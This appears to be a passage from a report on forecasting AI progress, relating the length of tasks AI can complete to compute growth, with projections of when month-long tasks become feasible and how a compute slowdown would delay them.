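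OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, about 3.3-fold a year. If the two kept growing at the same rate as each other, slowing compute growth to 1.8-fold a year would make any given increase take twice as long, and the horizon would double every 14 months. At 1.5-fold growth, it would double about every 21 months.

To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. The relationship weakened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

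Under OpenAI's 2025 spending projection, in which compute growth slows around 2028, the model predicts that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. OpenAI's spending has since exceeded older forecasts, so those dates are probably too late, but the modeled relationship between compute growth and AI progress could still hold.

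The biggest weakness is the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI rapidly without more chips. If AI does more of the research, progress could slow much less than compute growth does. Amodei told Patel that AI already wrote 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic, though he called that a very weak measure of productivity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, without a formula, that progress would depend more on algorithms if returns disappoint and companies cut investment.

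If companies stopped increasing their orders in early 2027, deliveries based on earlier orders would keep growing until the middle of 2028. Labs would then need months to train, test and release models on the last of that compute, so the first models affected by the slowdown might not come out until 2029. Labs could delay the effect a little further by moving compute from customers to training, although Anthropic, which already uses most of its compute for research, has less left to move than OpenAI.
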